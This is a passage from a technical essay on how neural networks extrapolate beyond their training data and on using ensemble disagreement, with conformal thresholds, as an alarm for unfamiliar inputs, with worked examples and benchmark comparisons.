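For this particular pair, a large enough sample would show which function is true, and error-free measurements would show it at once. A small change to the example makes the two possibilities identical throughout the window. In one possible world, the truth is the sine everywhere, while in another it is the sine up to π and then the polynomial, lowered by 0.007 so that the two parts join. Any method that uses only measurements from the window will return the same prediction in both worlds, or the same spread of predictions if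 the method involves chance. At 2π, the truth is 0 in one world and 11.9 in the other, so any single prediction is wrong by at least 5.9 in one of them. At 3π, the error in one of the worlds is at least 397. This holds for any number of measurements and any precision. Testing the method on held-out data from the window does not help, because those data are also the same in both worlds.

Aguilar and colleagues use an even simpler pair in one of their proofs. One curve is zero everywhere, and the other is max(0, *r*(*x* − *b*)), where *b* is the right-hand edge of the window and *r* is any positive number. A single ReLU unit can compute the second curve. Adding this unit to a trained network changes none of its predictions on the training data, but adds *r* to the slope beyond *b*. Further training would normally not change the unit, because its output is zero on every example and small adjustments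 to it do not affect the loss. Some training procedures also shrink all weights regardless of the data, which would gradually remove the unit.

Aguilar and colleagues also fitted several models to error-free data from the window and measured their errors between π and 3π. The table gives each error as a percentage of the true curve's average size, so always predicting zero would score 100%. SINDy searches for short formulas, and TimesFM is a large pretrained forecasting model.

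| Model | Input | Data from | Error if the sine is true | Error if the polynomial is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | *x* | sine | 156% | 101% |
| Neural network | *x* | polynomial | 154% | 101% |
| Neural network | sin *x* and cos *x* | sine | 0.3% | 99.8% |
| SINDy | *x* | sine | over 9,999% | 43% |
| SINDy | *x* | polynomial | over 9,999% | 0% |
| TimesFM | *x* | sine | 9% | 99.8% |
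| TimesFM | *x* | polynomial | 10% | 99.8% |

With *x* as its input, the neural network fitted both curves to within 1% inside the window but followed neither outside it. Whichever curve the data came from, SINDy's continuation resembled the polynomial and TimesFM's resembled the sine.

### What trained networks do outside the data

Because the training data don't determine the function's values outside their range, the network's design and training determine how it extrapolates. Experiments in 1992 showed that simple networks extrapolate polynomials badly, but most of the theory about what they do instead dates from 2018 or later.

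Outside their training data, ReLU networks mostly continue in straight lines. Beyond its breakpoint, each unit is either zero or a sloping line, so past the last breakpoint the whole network is a straight line. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, showed that this happens soon after the data end. They proved that in infinitely wide two-layer networks, the slope along any direction from the origin settles to a constant, with a deviation that shrinks in proportion to one over the distance. In their experiments with ordinary networks of various sizes, a straight line accounted for more than 99% of the variation in predictions outside the training range. These networks failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions.

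Rocha and colleagues fitted *x*² on the interval from −3 to 3 with three activation functions. The slope of *x*² at 3 is 6, so a ReLU network that continued along the tangent would predict 6*x* − 9. At *x* = 6 this gives 27, but the true value is 36.

Many language models instead use GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU that Xu and colleagues' theorem does not cover. Rocha and colleagues' GELU network also became linear far from the data, with slopes of 5.50 on the right and −5.93 on the left. It returned about 1,100 at *x* = 200 and about 1,180 at *x* = −200, while the true value at both points is 40,000. A single GELU unit flattens out on one side, but the network's output kept growing on both sides because 34 of its 64 units had positive input weights and kept growing on the right, while the other 30 kept growing on the left.

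The sigmoid network's output levelled off near 20 on one side of the training interval and near 23 on the other. *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* (Dakhmouche and Gorji, 2025) proves that networks with sigmoid or similar units approach a constant exponentially fast as the input moves away from the training interval. That constant can be far from the last value in the training data, which was 9 here.

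A classifier whose scores are linear far from the data usually becomes overconfident there. It computes a score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities, and the gap between the two highest scores usually keeps growing with distance. If there are two classes and the gap is 0.1 times the distance from the origin, the probability of the leading class is 73% at a distance of 10, 99.3% at 50 and 99.995% at 100. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that ReLU classifiers behave similarly in almost every direction, under a very mild condition on the network. Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common correction for overconfidence, only moves the effect further out. The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit, so it does not directly apply to photographs, whose pixels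 have a maximum brightness.

Many current networks also contain layer normalisation, which rescales the values inside a layer to a standard average and spread, so an input a thousand times too large produces internal values of ordinary size. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that in infinitely wide, fully trained networks, one such operation anywhere in the network keeps the output, averaged over random starting parameters, within a fixed limit however distant the input. Without it, some training sets lead to average outputs that grow without limit. The guarantee depends on the training as well as the design, since a network with layer normalisation can reach the lowest possible loss with parameters that produce arbitrarily large outputs. A bounded prediction can also be wrong. In the paper's small experiments, the normalised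 networks soon levelled off, while the ordinary ones continued the local trend, which was correct when the true function was a straight line.

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) studied networks with many input values, such as those for images and text. They found that as inputs become less like the training data, the networks' predictions often tend towards a constant. This constant is the prediction that would minimise the training loss if the network had to ignore its input. With a squared-error loss it is the average training answer, and for a classifier it is the share of each class in the training data. They observed this on eight datasets, with exceptions that included adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to mislead the network.

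In Kang and colleagues' explanation, unfamiliar inputs overlap less with the patterns that the later layers respond to, so the signal from the input shrinks as it passes through the network. The output then depends mainly on the constants that each layer adds. When they set the signal to zero, those constants alone gave nearly the best constant prediction.

This is compatible with the result of Hein and colleagues, because they considered inputs that grow without limit, and a distorted or unfamiliar photograph is distant in a different way. Falling back on a constant is useful in a single classifier because it lowers confidence on novel inputs, but it is a drawback in an ensemble, since members that fall back on the same constant agree.

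Designers can also choose what the network falls back on. Kang and colleagues trained classifiers to predict the reward for each possible response, with 1 for naming the right class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. If there are ten equally common classes, the average reward for naming any one of them is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5. A network that falls back on these averages therefore declines to answer, because 0 is higher than −3.5. The method worked well on unfamiliar inputs in their experiments, though they say they do not yet know exactly when networks will revert to the averages.

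### When extrapolation succeeds

Networks sometimes extrapolate very well. In the examples below, the network's design, its inputs or an added assumption supplied information missing from the training data about how the function behaves outside the training range.

Extrapolation is simplest when the target continues beyond the training data in the same way the network does. Rocha and colleagues note that a ReLU network trained on |*x*|, over an interval that includes zero, extrapolates with essentially no error, because both the function and the network continue in straight lines. A ReLU network can represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth, but after training on three of them it will miss the other forty-seven, because their corners are not in the data. With several inputs, extrapolation can fail even for a linear target. Xu and colleagues found much larger errors when the training data covered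 only some directions, such as when one input never varied.

Suitable inputs can turn extrapolation into interpolation. In the table above, the network that received sin *x* and cos *x* had an error of 0.3% on the sine outside the window. Each pair (cos *x*, sin *x*) is a point on a circle, and the training window covers the whole circle, so values of *x* outside the window produce no new inputs. But choosing these inputs assumes that the curve repeats every 2π. If the true curve had been the polynomial, the error would have been 99.8%.

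A good fit inside the window does not confirm the assumption. In another experiment with periodic targets, Aguilar and colleagues gave the network waves whose frequency was 10% too low. Compared with using the right frequency, this halved the error inside the window but made the error outside about thirty times as large.

The network's architecture can supply the same kind of information. One algorithm for finding shortest routes repeatedly updates each place's distance from the start. It adds each neighbour's current distance to the length of the connecting road and keeps the smallest total. Xu and colleagues report that when the architecture takes the minimum, the trained parts only have to learn addition, which is linear, and the network extrapolates well to new maps. When the architecture takes a sum instead, the trained parts have to learn the minimum, and the network extrapolates worse.

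Changing the architecture can also reduce the error on one target function and increase it on another. Dakhmouche and Gorji combined subnetworks of different depths, which reduced the average squared error on a sine from 1.17 to 0.08. The same change raised the error on the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped curve, from 0.002 to 0.008.

Known physical laws are a stronger source of information. Kepler's third law relates the length of a planet's year to its distance from its star and the star's mass, and it is linear in the logarithms of these quantities. Aguilar and colleagues fitted models to 1,881 planets that orbit within half the Earth-Sun distance of their star, then tested them on 481 planets further out. A neural network given the plain distances and masses had an error of 7% on the training range and 79% beyond it. A linear regression on the logarithms had an error of 4% on both. It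 also recovered the law's exponents almost exactly, with 1.493 for distance and −0.493 for mass, where the theory gives 1.5 and −0.5. A neural network given the same logarithms still had an error of 61% on the outer planets, so the model also had to continue in a straight line. The test may be somewhat easy, because astronomers often use this law to calculate a planet's distance from the length of its year.

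The same approach can work on images. Aguilar and colleagues trained a network to recognise tumours in tissue samples from three hospitals and tested it on a fourth, where the laboratory stained its samples differently. There, its AUROC for telling tumours from normal tissue was 0.75. Correcting the colours with a model of how dyes absorb light raised it to 0.98. Simply standardising each image's colours worked equally well, so the detailed physics was probably unnecessary. The improvement came from someone's knowledge that differences in stain have nothing to do with cancer.

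Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, needs less specific knowledge. Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026), in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, start from the fact that there is no information where there are no data, so any guarantee needs further assumptions. For a single quantity such as daily rainfall, the usual assumption is that values above a high threshold *u* approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution, as they do for most standard distributions. If a day exceeds *u* with probability *q*, the level that a day exceeds with a smaller probability *p* is about

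*u* + (*c*/γ) × ((*q*/*p*)^γ − 1)

The scale *c* and the shape γ are estimated from the largest observations. Suppose 1% of days have more than 50 mm of rain and *c* is 10 mm. The level exceeded on one day in 10,000 is then 126 mm if γ = 0.2, but 183 mm if γ = 0.4. A record of 1,000 days contains only about ten days above 50 mm, which is very little data for estimating γ. The formula also extends only the tail of the known process, so it will fail if a different mechanism takes over at the extremes, as in Sornette's dragon-kings.

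Engelke and colleagues also review assumptions about the curve itself. Shen and Meinshausen assume that random noise is added to the input before the function acts, so that the output is *f*(*x* + noise). The noise sometimes moves an input at the edge of the data slightly past it, and the output then shows the value of *f* there. Pfister and Bühlmann assume that the curve's derivatives outside the data stay within their range inside it, which gives an upper and a lower limit instead of a single prediction. For the sine, whose slope within the window lies between −1 and 1, the limits at 2π are −3.14 and 3.14. That range includes the true value of 0 and excludes the polynomial's 11.9. It would also exclude the true value if the curve turned sharply upwards after π.

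Model builders can test some of these assumptions by holding back the data nearest the edge. In 300 trials with a sine function, Aguilar and colleagues chose among four sets of inputs by comparing errors on a strip just outside the training window. This method picked the periodic inputs every time, compared with 81% of trials for ordinary cross-validation, which holds back parts of the window itself. The test works only if the wrong candidates have larger errors within the strip. In the two-peaked example, holding back the training points nearest zero would test how well a model continues down the side of the first peak, but not whether it predicts the second.

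## Training a plain ensemble and setting its alarm

To use an ensemble as an alarm, a builder has to train its members, calculate how much they disagree on each new input, and choose the level of disagreement that triggers the alarm.

### Training the members

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues first change what each network outputs. A network that predicts a number normally returns just that number. In their version it returns a mean μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*), which estimates how noisy the answer is. Apart from a constant, the loss for one example is

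½ ln σ²(*x*) + (*y* − μ(*x*))² / 2σ²(*x*)

If the predicted mean is wrong by 2, the loss is 2.00 when the predicted variance is 1, 1.19 when it is 4, and 1.51 when it is 16. The loss is lowest when the variance equals the squared error, so training discourages predicting too little or too much noise. A classifier already outputs probabilities, and its usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct class. Both losses are proper scoring rules, so their expected value is lowest when the prediction matches the true probabilities.

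After that, *M* members of the same design train as described earlier, each from its own random start and on the whole dataset in its own random order. They do not interact, so they can train at the same time on separate machines. For a classifier, the ensemble's prediction is the average of the members' probabilities for each class.

Adversarial training is an optional extra. For each example, the program makes a copy, shifts the copy's input values by 1% of their range in the direction that raises the loss, and trains on both. This helped on handwritten digits. On photographs of house numbers, it helped a single network slightly, and the benefit shrank as the ensemble grew.

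Lakshminarayanan and colleagues illustrated the procedure with twenty noisy points from the curve *y* = *x*³. Five networks trained with the ordinary squared error estimated the uncertainty less accurately than a single network that also learned a variance. Combining five networks that learned a variance improved the estimate further, especially far from the data.

### How many members, and what they cost

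The default of five networks is a compromise. On ImageNet, an ensemble of five misclassified 19.1% of photographs, compared with 22.2% for a single network, while an ensemble of ten misclassified only slightly fewer, 18.7%.

Those figures are for familiar photographs. Using more members also makes an alarm's score more reliable. If the members' predictions on an input behave like random draws from a bell curve, the variance calculated from five members is typically off by about 71% of its true value. The error falls to 47% with ten members and is still 20% with fifty. A small ensemble can therefore give quite different scores to two equally unfamiliar inputs.

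An ensemble of *M* networks takes *M* times as much computation to train and *M* times as much storage as a single network. *Courtroom Analogy* (Yoon and Kim, 2026), which proposes a single-network alternative, uses an image classifier with about 15 million parameters, so five copies have about 74 million. In its tests on a consumer graphics card, an ensemble of five took 35 milliseconds to process a batch of 64 small photographs, compared with 13 to 14 milliseconds for methods that run one network once.

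Lakshminarayanan and colleagues suggest distilling the ensemble into a smaller model when memory is limited. But ordinary distillation trains one network to imitate the ensemble's average, so it discards the disagreement among its members that the alarm depends on.

### Bootstrap resampling and dropout

The bootstrap is an older way to make the members differ. Each member trains on its own sample of *N* examples, drawn with replacement from the *N* available. The chance that a given example appears at least once is 1 − (1 − 1/*N*)^*N*, or about 63% for large *N*, so each member misses more than a third of the data. This helps when the models would otherwise all come out the same. Neural networks already differ because they start from different random weights, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that the bootstrap made their ensembles worse.

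Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained network. Dropout switches off random units at each training step, and the Monte Carlo version also does this during prediction. Running the same input through the network ten times gives ten somewhat different predictions. Training takes much less computation than training an ensemble, but in Yoon and Kim's test ten runs took 60 milliseconds, longer than the ensemble of five took. The predictions also come from variants of one network that share its parameters. In Lakshminarayanan and colleagues' test with letters, dropout still made highly confident predictions for some letters, while the ensemble's uncertainty rose much faster as it gained members.

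### Scoring the disagreement

For numerical predictions, the disagreement score is the variance of the members' means. The ensemble's total variance has two parts:

total variance = average of the members' σ² + variance of the members' μ

Suppose five members forecast tomorrow's temperature. If all five predict 10 degrees, each with a variance of 4, the total variance is 4 and the disagreement is 0. If they predict 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 degrees, each with a variance of 2, the total is again 4, but disagreement accounts for half of it. An alarm for unfamiliar inputs should use only the disagreement, because the average of the members' variances measures aleatoric uncertainty.

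For classification, the corresponding score is mutual information. With *p̄* for the average of the members' predictions *p*₁ to *p*_M, it is

disagreement = H(*p̄*) − (1/*M*) Σ H(*p*ₘ), where H(*p*) = −Σ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ

The sum in H runs over the classes. Natural logarithms give the result in nats, and one bit is 0.693 nats. Here are two ensembles of five with two possible classes, A and B:

| Members' probabilities for A | Average for A | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Disagreement |
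|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.598 | 0.674 | 0.056 | 0.618 |
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.600 | 0.673 | 0.673 | 0 |

Almost all of the total in the first case comes from conflict between the members, and none of it does in the second.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues define disagreement slightly differently, as the sum of the members' Kullback–Leibler divergences from the average prediction. This sum is always *M* times the mutual information, so it ranks inputs in the same order. With five members, mutual information cannot exceed ln 5, or 1.61 nats, even if there are a thousand classes and each member gives all its probability to a different one.

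One could also add up the variances of the class probabilities. Toure and Stephens (2026) point out in *Not Just How Much, But Where* that this score can hide disagreement about a rare but dangerous class. If a class has an average probability of 0.01, its variance can't be greater than 0.0099, however strongly the members disagree about it. They correct for this by dividing each class's variance by twice its average probability. The sum of these terms over classes approximates the mutual information, and the separate terms show which classes the members disagree about.

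All of these scores measure how much the members differ, which is not quite the same as how unfamiliar the input is.

### Choosing the threshold

A disagreement of 0.618 nats is high for two classes, but whether it should raise an alarm depends on how often familiar inputs score that high. The builder therefore sets aside some in-distribution examples, called the calibration set, and calculates the ensemble's score on each. These must not be training examples, because the members have all fitted those and probably disagree unusually little on them. A threshold based on their scores would cause too many false alarms.

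Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, describe how to turn the scores into a guarantee. With *n* calibration scores, and with high scores indicating unfamiliar inputs, the conformal p-value of a new input is

*p* = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new one) / (*n* + 1)

The alarm goes off if *p* is no greater than the chosen false alarm rate. Suppose there are 99 calibration scores and three of them are at least as high as the new input's. Then *p* = 4/100, so the alarm goes off if the chosen rate is 5% but not if it is 1%.

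The method requires exchangeability, which means that the calibration inputs and a new familiar input are equally likely to arrive in any order. Independent draws from the same process are exchangeable. The new score is then equally likely to have any of the *n* + 1 ranks. When *n* = 99, it has one of the four highest ranks with probability 4%, and ties can only lower the chance of an alarm. The argument does not depend on how good the networks are or how their scores are distributed.

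An input that scores higher than all *n* calibration points gets the smallest possible p-value, 1/(*n* + 1). An alarm with a guaranteed false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 goes off only when the p-value is at most 1/100,000, which requires *n* to be at least 99,999. With exactly 99,999 points, it goes off only when a new input scores higher than every calibration point, so a single odd example can determine the threshold.

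Collecting that many points may be difficult because successive pictures from a camera are nearly identical. A camera that takes ten pictures a second produces 100,000 in less than three hours, but they all come from one drive, in one kind of weather, and are not exchangeable with a picture from next month.

### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets the builder might have drawn. Bates and colleagues warn that someone with an "unlucky" set can have too many false alarms for as long as the system uses it. If the scores are continuous and the alarm goes off for the top *k* of the *n* + 1 ranks, the false alarm rate for a particular calibration set follows a Beta(*k*, *n* + 1 − *k*) distribution. With 99,999 points and *k* = 1, the true rate has a 37% chance of being above 1 in 100,000 and a 5% chance of being more than three times that. To be 95%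 sure of staying below 1 in 100,000, the builder would need about 300,000 points.

A stricter threshold can provide the same assurance at less extreme rates. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) gives a procedure to search for one. With 999 calibration points and a target of 1%, the ordinary rule raises an alarm when *p* ≤ 0.010. To be 90% sure that the true rate is at most 1%, the builder has to lower the threshold to *p* ≤ 0.006, but the alarm will then miss more novel inputs.

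The calibration set also has to be free of outliers. Suppose ten of those 999 examples are unnoticed outliers with the ten highest scores. A new input that scores higher than every ordinary example but lower than all ten outliers gets *p* = 11/1,000, so at a target of 1% the alarm does not go off. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) reports that contamination often reduces detections in this way and lowers the false alarm rate below the target. If the outliers score lower than familiar inputs, as they might when the ensemble members agree on them, contamination can instead push the false alarm rate above the target.

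Testing many inputs against one calibration set also makes their p-values slightly correlated, because an unusual calibration set affects all of them. This matters if an engineer combines a day's p-values to check whether the day as a whole was normal. Bates and colleagues show that Fisher's test, a standard way of combining them, can then give far too many false alarms. With three times as many test inputs as calibration points, a test designed to give false alarms 5% of the time gives them 20.5% of the time. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, a common way to limit the share of false alarms among flagged inputs, still works on average.

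The guarantee also doesn't apply separately to each kind of familiar input. If one photograph in 10,000 shows a hairless cat, the alarm could go off for every hairless cat and add only 0.01 percentage points to the false alarm rate.

Training and calibrating an ensemble this way doesn't guarantee that it will detect black swans. If a random number generator replaced the ensemble and were calibrated the same way with a target of 1%, the alarm would go off for 1% of familiar inputs, as intended, but also for only 1% of black swans. An ensemble could do even worse if its members all continue as the same flat line beyond the training data, because they would then agree on black swans. The calibration set contains no novel inputs, so calibration doesn't test how the members behave on them.

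### An early example in robotics

*Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (Contreras, Shorinwa and Schwager, 2024) describes such an alarm for a simulated car that meets a pedestrian crossing the road. An ensemble of small networks, trained on recordings of real pedestrians, predicts where the person will walk. The car repeatedly plans a few time steps ahead to avoid the predicted path.

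Each prediction is a position with more than one coordinate, so the disagreement is a covariance matrix instead of a single variance. Contreras and colleagues use the matrix's largest singular value, which is the variance in the direction where the members differ most. For calibration, they removed one random point from each recorded walk and trained the networks on the rest. Taking only one point per walk avoids near-copies. They aimed for a false alarm rate of 4% and obtained 4.4%, within the expected variation.

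The networks trained on the points just before and after each calibration point but on no part of a new pedestrian's walk, so they may disagree somewhat more on new walks, even ordinary ones, than on the calibration points. The false alarm rate is also per time step. If the steps were independent, a 4% rate would produce at least one false alarm in 56% of twenty-step walks. Real steps are correlated, so the share would probably be lower.

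When the alarm goes off, the car stops using the prediction and avoids every place the pedestrian could reach at an assumed maximum speed. To test this, Contreras and colleagues altered some held-out recordings so that the pedestrian ran straight at the car. The car avoided every collision and reached its goal in most runs. Another method, which relied on its calibrated predictions, was less safe with these pedestrians, and one that always allowed for a wide range of movements was too cautious with ordinary pedestrians.

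The running pedestrian is a gray swan, since the researchers thought of it themselves. But the fallback depends only on the speed limit, not on the kind of unusual behaviour. If the alarm goes off, the fallback would protect the car from a pedestrian who dances or walks backwards, but perhaps not from someone on an electric scooter.

Contreras and colleagues also applied the detector to Trajectron++, a larger model that predicts the movements of many road users at once. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) cites their work and uses conformal methods with occasional human feedback.

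### Responding to an alarm

Besides switching to a cautious controller, a system can use a simpler model or ask a person, two options that Lakshminarayanan and colleagues mention for predictions with low confidence. Asking a person suits a hospital better than a moving car, where nobody has time to reply. A system can also abstain if having no answer is acceptable.

The best score depends on how the system responds to an alarm. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* shows that a system that abstains to avoid errors should rank inputs by expected loss, which in practice means total uncertainty. Such a system has good reason to abstain on an ambiguous photograph, even an entirely familiar one. Disagreement among the ensemble's members is more suitable when the response is meant for new situations, such as switching controllers or investigating what has changed.

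Abstaining on the most uncertain cases can also leave many serious errors. Toure and Stephens used a Bayesian neural network to grade eye disease from photographs of the retina. Such a network learns a probability distribution over its parameters and predicts using random draws from it. They set aside the 20% of cases with the highest mutual information. Among the remaining patients who needed treatment, the network graded 34% as not needing it. Ranking cases by disagreement about the serious grades instead reduced this to 30%.

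Another response is to label the flagged inputs and retrain on them. *probly*, the 2026 comparison of uncertainty methods, tested this by using each method to choose which inputs to label next. Ensembles did best on CIFAR-10, mainly because they were already better classifiers. On two tabular datasets, no method beat labeling the inputs where a single network's top two class probabilities were closest.

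### How plain ensembles score

In recent comparisons, a plain ensemble is a decent detector but seldom the best. The table gives results from four papers. The "near" datasets contain classes that resemble the training classes, and the "far" datasets contain images that differ more obviously.

| Training data | New data | Metric | Plain ensemble | Others | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | near | AUROC | 0.783 | single network 0.777, best method 0.806 | *probly* |
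| ImageNet | far | AUROC | 0.820 | single network 0.779, best method 0.828 | *probly* |
| CIFAR-10 | near | AUROC | 0.901 | single network 0.872, best method 0.918 | *probly* |
| CIFAR-10 | far | AUROC | 0.928 | single network 0.912, best method 0.952 | *probly* |
| Intensive-care patients | newborns | AUROC | 0.752 | Bayesian network 0.802 | Toure and Stephens |
| CIFAR-10 | house numbers | AUROC | 0.872 | dropout 0.835 | *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* |
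| CIFAR-10 | house numbers | AUPR | 0.848 | single-network method 0.916 | Yoon and Kim |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | AUPR | 0.892 | single-network method 0.893 | Yoon and Kim |

On ImageNet, the ensemble clearly beats a single network only on the far datasets, which are photographs of plants and animals and close-ups of textures. On the near datasets, its lead is 0.006, and a single network with rescaled confidence scored slightly higher than the ensemble, at 0.788. The ImageNet networks in this study started from published, pretrained parameters instead of random ones, which may have made the ensemble's members more alike than they would be under the original procedure.

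The best methods in all four *probly* rows are credal methods, which represent a prediction as a set of probability distributions. Some of them also train an ensemble, so part of the plain ensemble's shortfall may come from how it summarises its members' predictions. Ensembles that share parameters to reduce computation did worse. One of them, SubEnsemble, scored about 0.50 on both groups of CIFAR-10 tests, which is no better than guessing.

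The hospital test uses MIMIC-III, a collection of intensive-care records. Toure and Stephens trained networks to predict whether a patient would die, then tested whether newborns' records received higher uncertainty scores. The ensemble's AUROC was almost the same for all three disagreement scores, at 0.752 for mutual information, 0.750 for variance and 0.753 for their own score. An AUROC of 0.752 means that if a newborn is paired with a patient of the kind the networks trained on, the newborn receives the lower uncertainty score about a quarter of the time. If the record includes the patient's age, a simple age check would detect newborns better than any of these scores.

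The two results for CIFAR-10 and house numbers are not comparable, although they look similar. AUPR is the area under the precision–recall curve. Yoon and Kim treat familiar inputs as the class to find, so precision is the share of accepted inputs that are familiar. Unlike AUROC, AUPR depends on the ratio of familiar to unfamiliar inputs. The standard test sets contain 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs and 26,032 house numbers, so if a test uses all of them, guessing gives an AUPR of about 0.28 instead of 0.5. The networks in the two papers also had different architectures. Yoon and Kim's own method clearly beat the ensemble on house numbers but only matched it on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs much like the training data.

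None of these scores measures how many new inputs an alarm would detect at a guaranteed false alarm rate. As a rough illustration, suppose the disagreement scores of familiar and new inputs follow two bell curves of equal width, spaced to give an AUROC of 0.82, the ensemble's result on the far ImageNet datasets. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the alarm would detect about 15% of the new inputs. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, it would detect about 0.15%.

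## What disagreement measures, and when every member is wrong together

A linear model with two weights is enough to show where an ensemble's disagreement comes from. For an input (*x*₁, *x*₂), the model predicts

*ŷ* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂

The training data contain a single example, the input (1, 0) with the answer 1. The model fits it whenever *w*₁ is 1, whatever *w*₂ is, so every weight vector (1, *c*) has zero loss.

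Suppose the members of an ensemble start from random weights with mean 0 and standard deviation α. Training changes each weight in proportion to the input it multiplies. The second input is 0, so each member keeps its initial value of *w*₂.

| New input | Prediction of a member with weights (1, *c*) | Variance across members |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | *c* | α² |
| (2, 3) | 2 + 3*c* | 9α² |
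| (2, 0) | 2 | 0 |

At (0, 1), each member's prediction is its random starting value. With the same data, the variance is 0.01 if α = 0.1 and 1 if α = 1. At (2, 0), which is also outside the training data, every member predicts 2. If the first input is the load on a beam and the output is how far the beam bends, they all predict that twice the load will bend it twice as far, even if the beam would snap.

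### The formula for linear models

Robin Young's *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* gives the general rule. The model now has *d* weights, one for each number in the input. There are *n* training examples, fewer than *d*, and some set of weights fits them all exactly. Each member draws its starting weights from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation α, then trains by gradient descent in very small steps until it fits every example. The variance of the members' predictions at a new input *x* is then

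variance = α²‖P_N *x*‖²

The matrix P_N removes from *x* whatever a weighted sum of the training inputs can reproduce. If X is the table of training inputs, with one row per example, then P_N = I − Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹X, where I is the matrix that leaves every input unchanged and Xᵀ is X with its rows and columns swapped. The double bars stand for length. In the example above, P_N turns (2, 3) into (0, 3), which has a squared length of 9, so the variance is 9α². The training answers do not appear in the formula.

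Young tested the formula on a model with 60 weights and 20 training examples, using ensembles of 256 members. The measured variance differed from the prediction by a median of 1.9% as α varied by a factor of about 300.

Whether that variance is correct depends on the prior, a probability distribution that describes which weights were plausible before anyone saw the data. If the prior is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation τ, Bayes' rule gives a variance of τ²‖P_N *x*‖², so the ensemble's variance is (α/τ)² times the correct value. With α = 0.1 and τ = 1, it is a hundredth of what it should be. In Young's experiment, the two variances matched only when α equaled τ.

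A black swan alarm can still work despite that error because the factor is the same for every input. Changing α does not change which inputs score highest, and a threshold based on a calibration set scales by the same factor as the scores. The agreement at (2, 0) is a worse problem because it doesn't depend on α.

Ordinary training data can also make the members agree on inputs that are nothing like that data. If the beam's builder adds one training example at (1, 1), the two examples determine both weights, so all members agree on every input, including (1000, −1000). Neural networks are not linear and usually have far more weights than examples, so their disagreement seldom vanishes completely.

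### A coin in an unseen region

Young's other main example has two regions, A and B. In region A, every answer is a fair coin flip. In region B, the answers are either all heads or all tails, and a hidden coin flip decided which before anyone collected data. All the training data come from region A, and the task is to predict an answer in region B.

Before any observation in region B, the uncertainty is 1 bit, or 0.693 nats. It is all epistemic, because someone who knew the hidden result could predict the answer with certainty. A single observation in region B would remove it, but a million more flips in region A would not change it.

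This is a problem for the textbook definition of epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data can reduce. If "more data" means more of the same data, none of the uncertainty here is epistemic by that definition, although all of it is by the usual measure, mutual information. Young therefore distinguishes epistemic uncertainty that more of the same data would reduce from the kind that only data from elsewhere would reduce, as in the case of Taleb's turkey.

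In a noisy version, answers in region B match the hidden result only 90% of the time. The total uncertainty is still 0.693 nats, of which 0.325 is aleatoric and 0.368 epistemic. One observation in region B reduces the epistemic part to 0.146 nats, and ten reduce it to less than 0.01. If one record in 5,000 comes from region B, ordinary data collection helps, but slowly. Young's bound implies that, on average, at least a quarter of the epistemic uncertainty remains until there are about 3,900 records.

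More ordinary data can increase uncertainty about an unseen region. Young compared two possible worlds in which random smooth curves behave identically between −3 and 3 but vary by different amounts outside that range. As the number of training points inside the range rose from 2 to 32, the epistemic uncertainty at 4 rose from 0.0115 to 0.0145 nats. Extra points make each world's prediction at 4 more precise, so the two predictions are easier to tell apart, but the points carry no information about which world is real.

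Young tested such a case by training groups of eight small networks on the noisy coin problem. The networks' disagreement fell from 0.231 nats early in training to 0.00035 nats by the end. The true epistemic uncertainty was 0.368 nats throughout, about a thousand times the final disagreement.

The networks converged because they trained on answers from many simulated worlds, half with a hidden head and half with a hidden tail. Across these worlds, the prediction with the lowest expected loss is 50%, so every member learned to predict 50%. To represent the epistemic uncertainty correctly, half the members would have had to predict 10% and the other half 90%, and each would have had a higher loss. A calibration check would not reveal the problem, since heads comes up in half the worlds.

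This experiment is closest to training a model on many datasets and then having it make predictions about a new one. A plain ensemble trains on one dataset and receives no answers from region B, so it is closer to the linear example, where the random starts determine the disagreement. In both cases, the formula for the disagreement contains the details of training but not the true epistemic uncertainty.

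### Wider networks disagree less

In *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2025) studied models closer to neural networks. Each model has a layer of fixed random hidden units, and training changes only the weights that combine them. There are more units than training examples, so every model can fit the data exactly. They proved that, under mild conditions, the average of infinitely many such models is the same function as a single model with infinitely many units.

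The variance among members therefore equals the expected squared difference between one member's prediction and that of an infinitely wide model, so disagreement measures how much a member's prediction would change if that network were much larger.

In one special case, this quantity is proportional to a standard measure of uncertainty. If the outputs of the hidden units follow a normal distribution, then

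variance at *x* = *r*²(*x*) × *s* / (*D* − *N* − 1)

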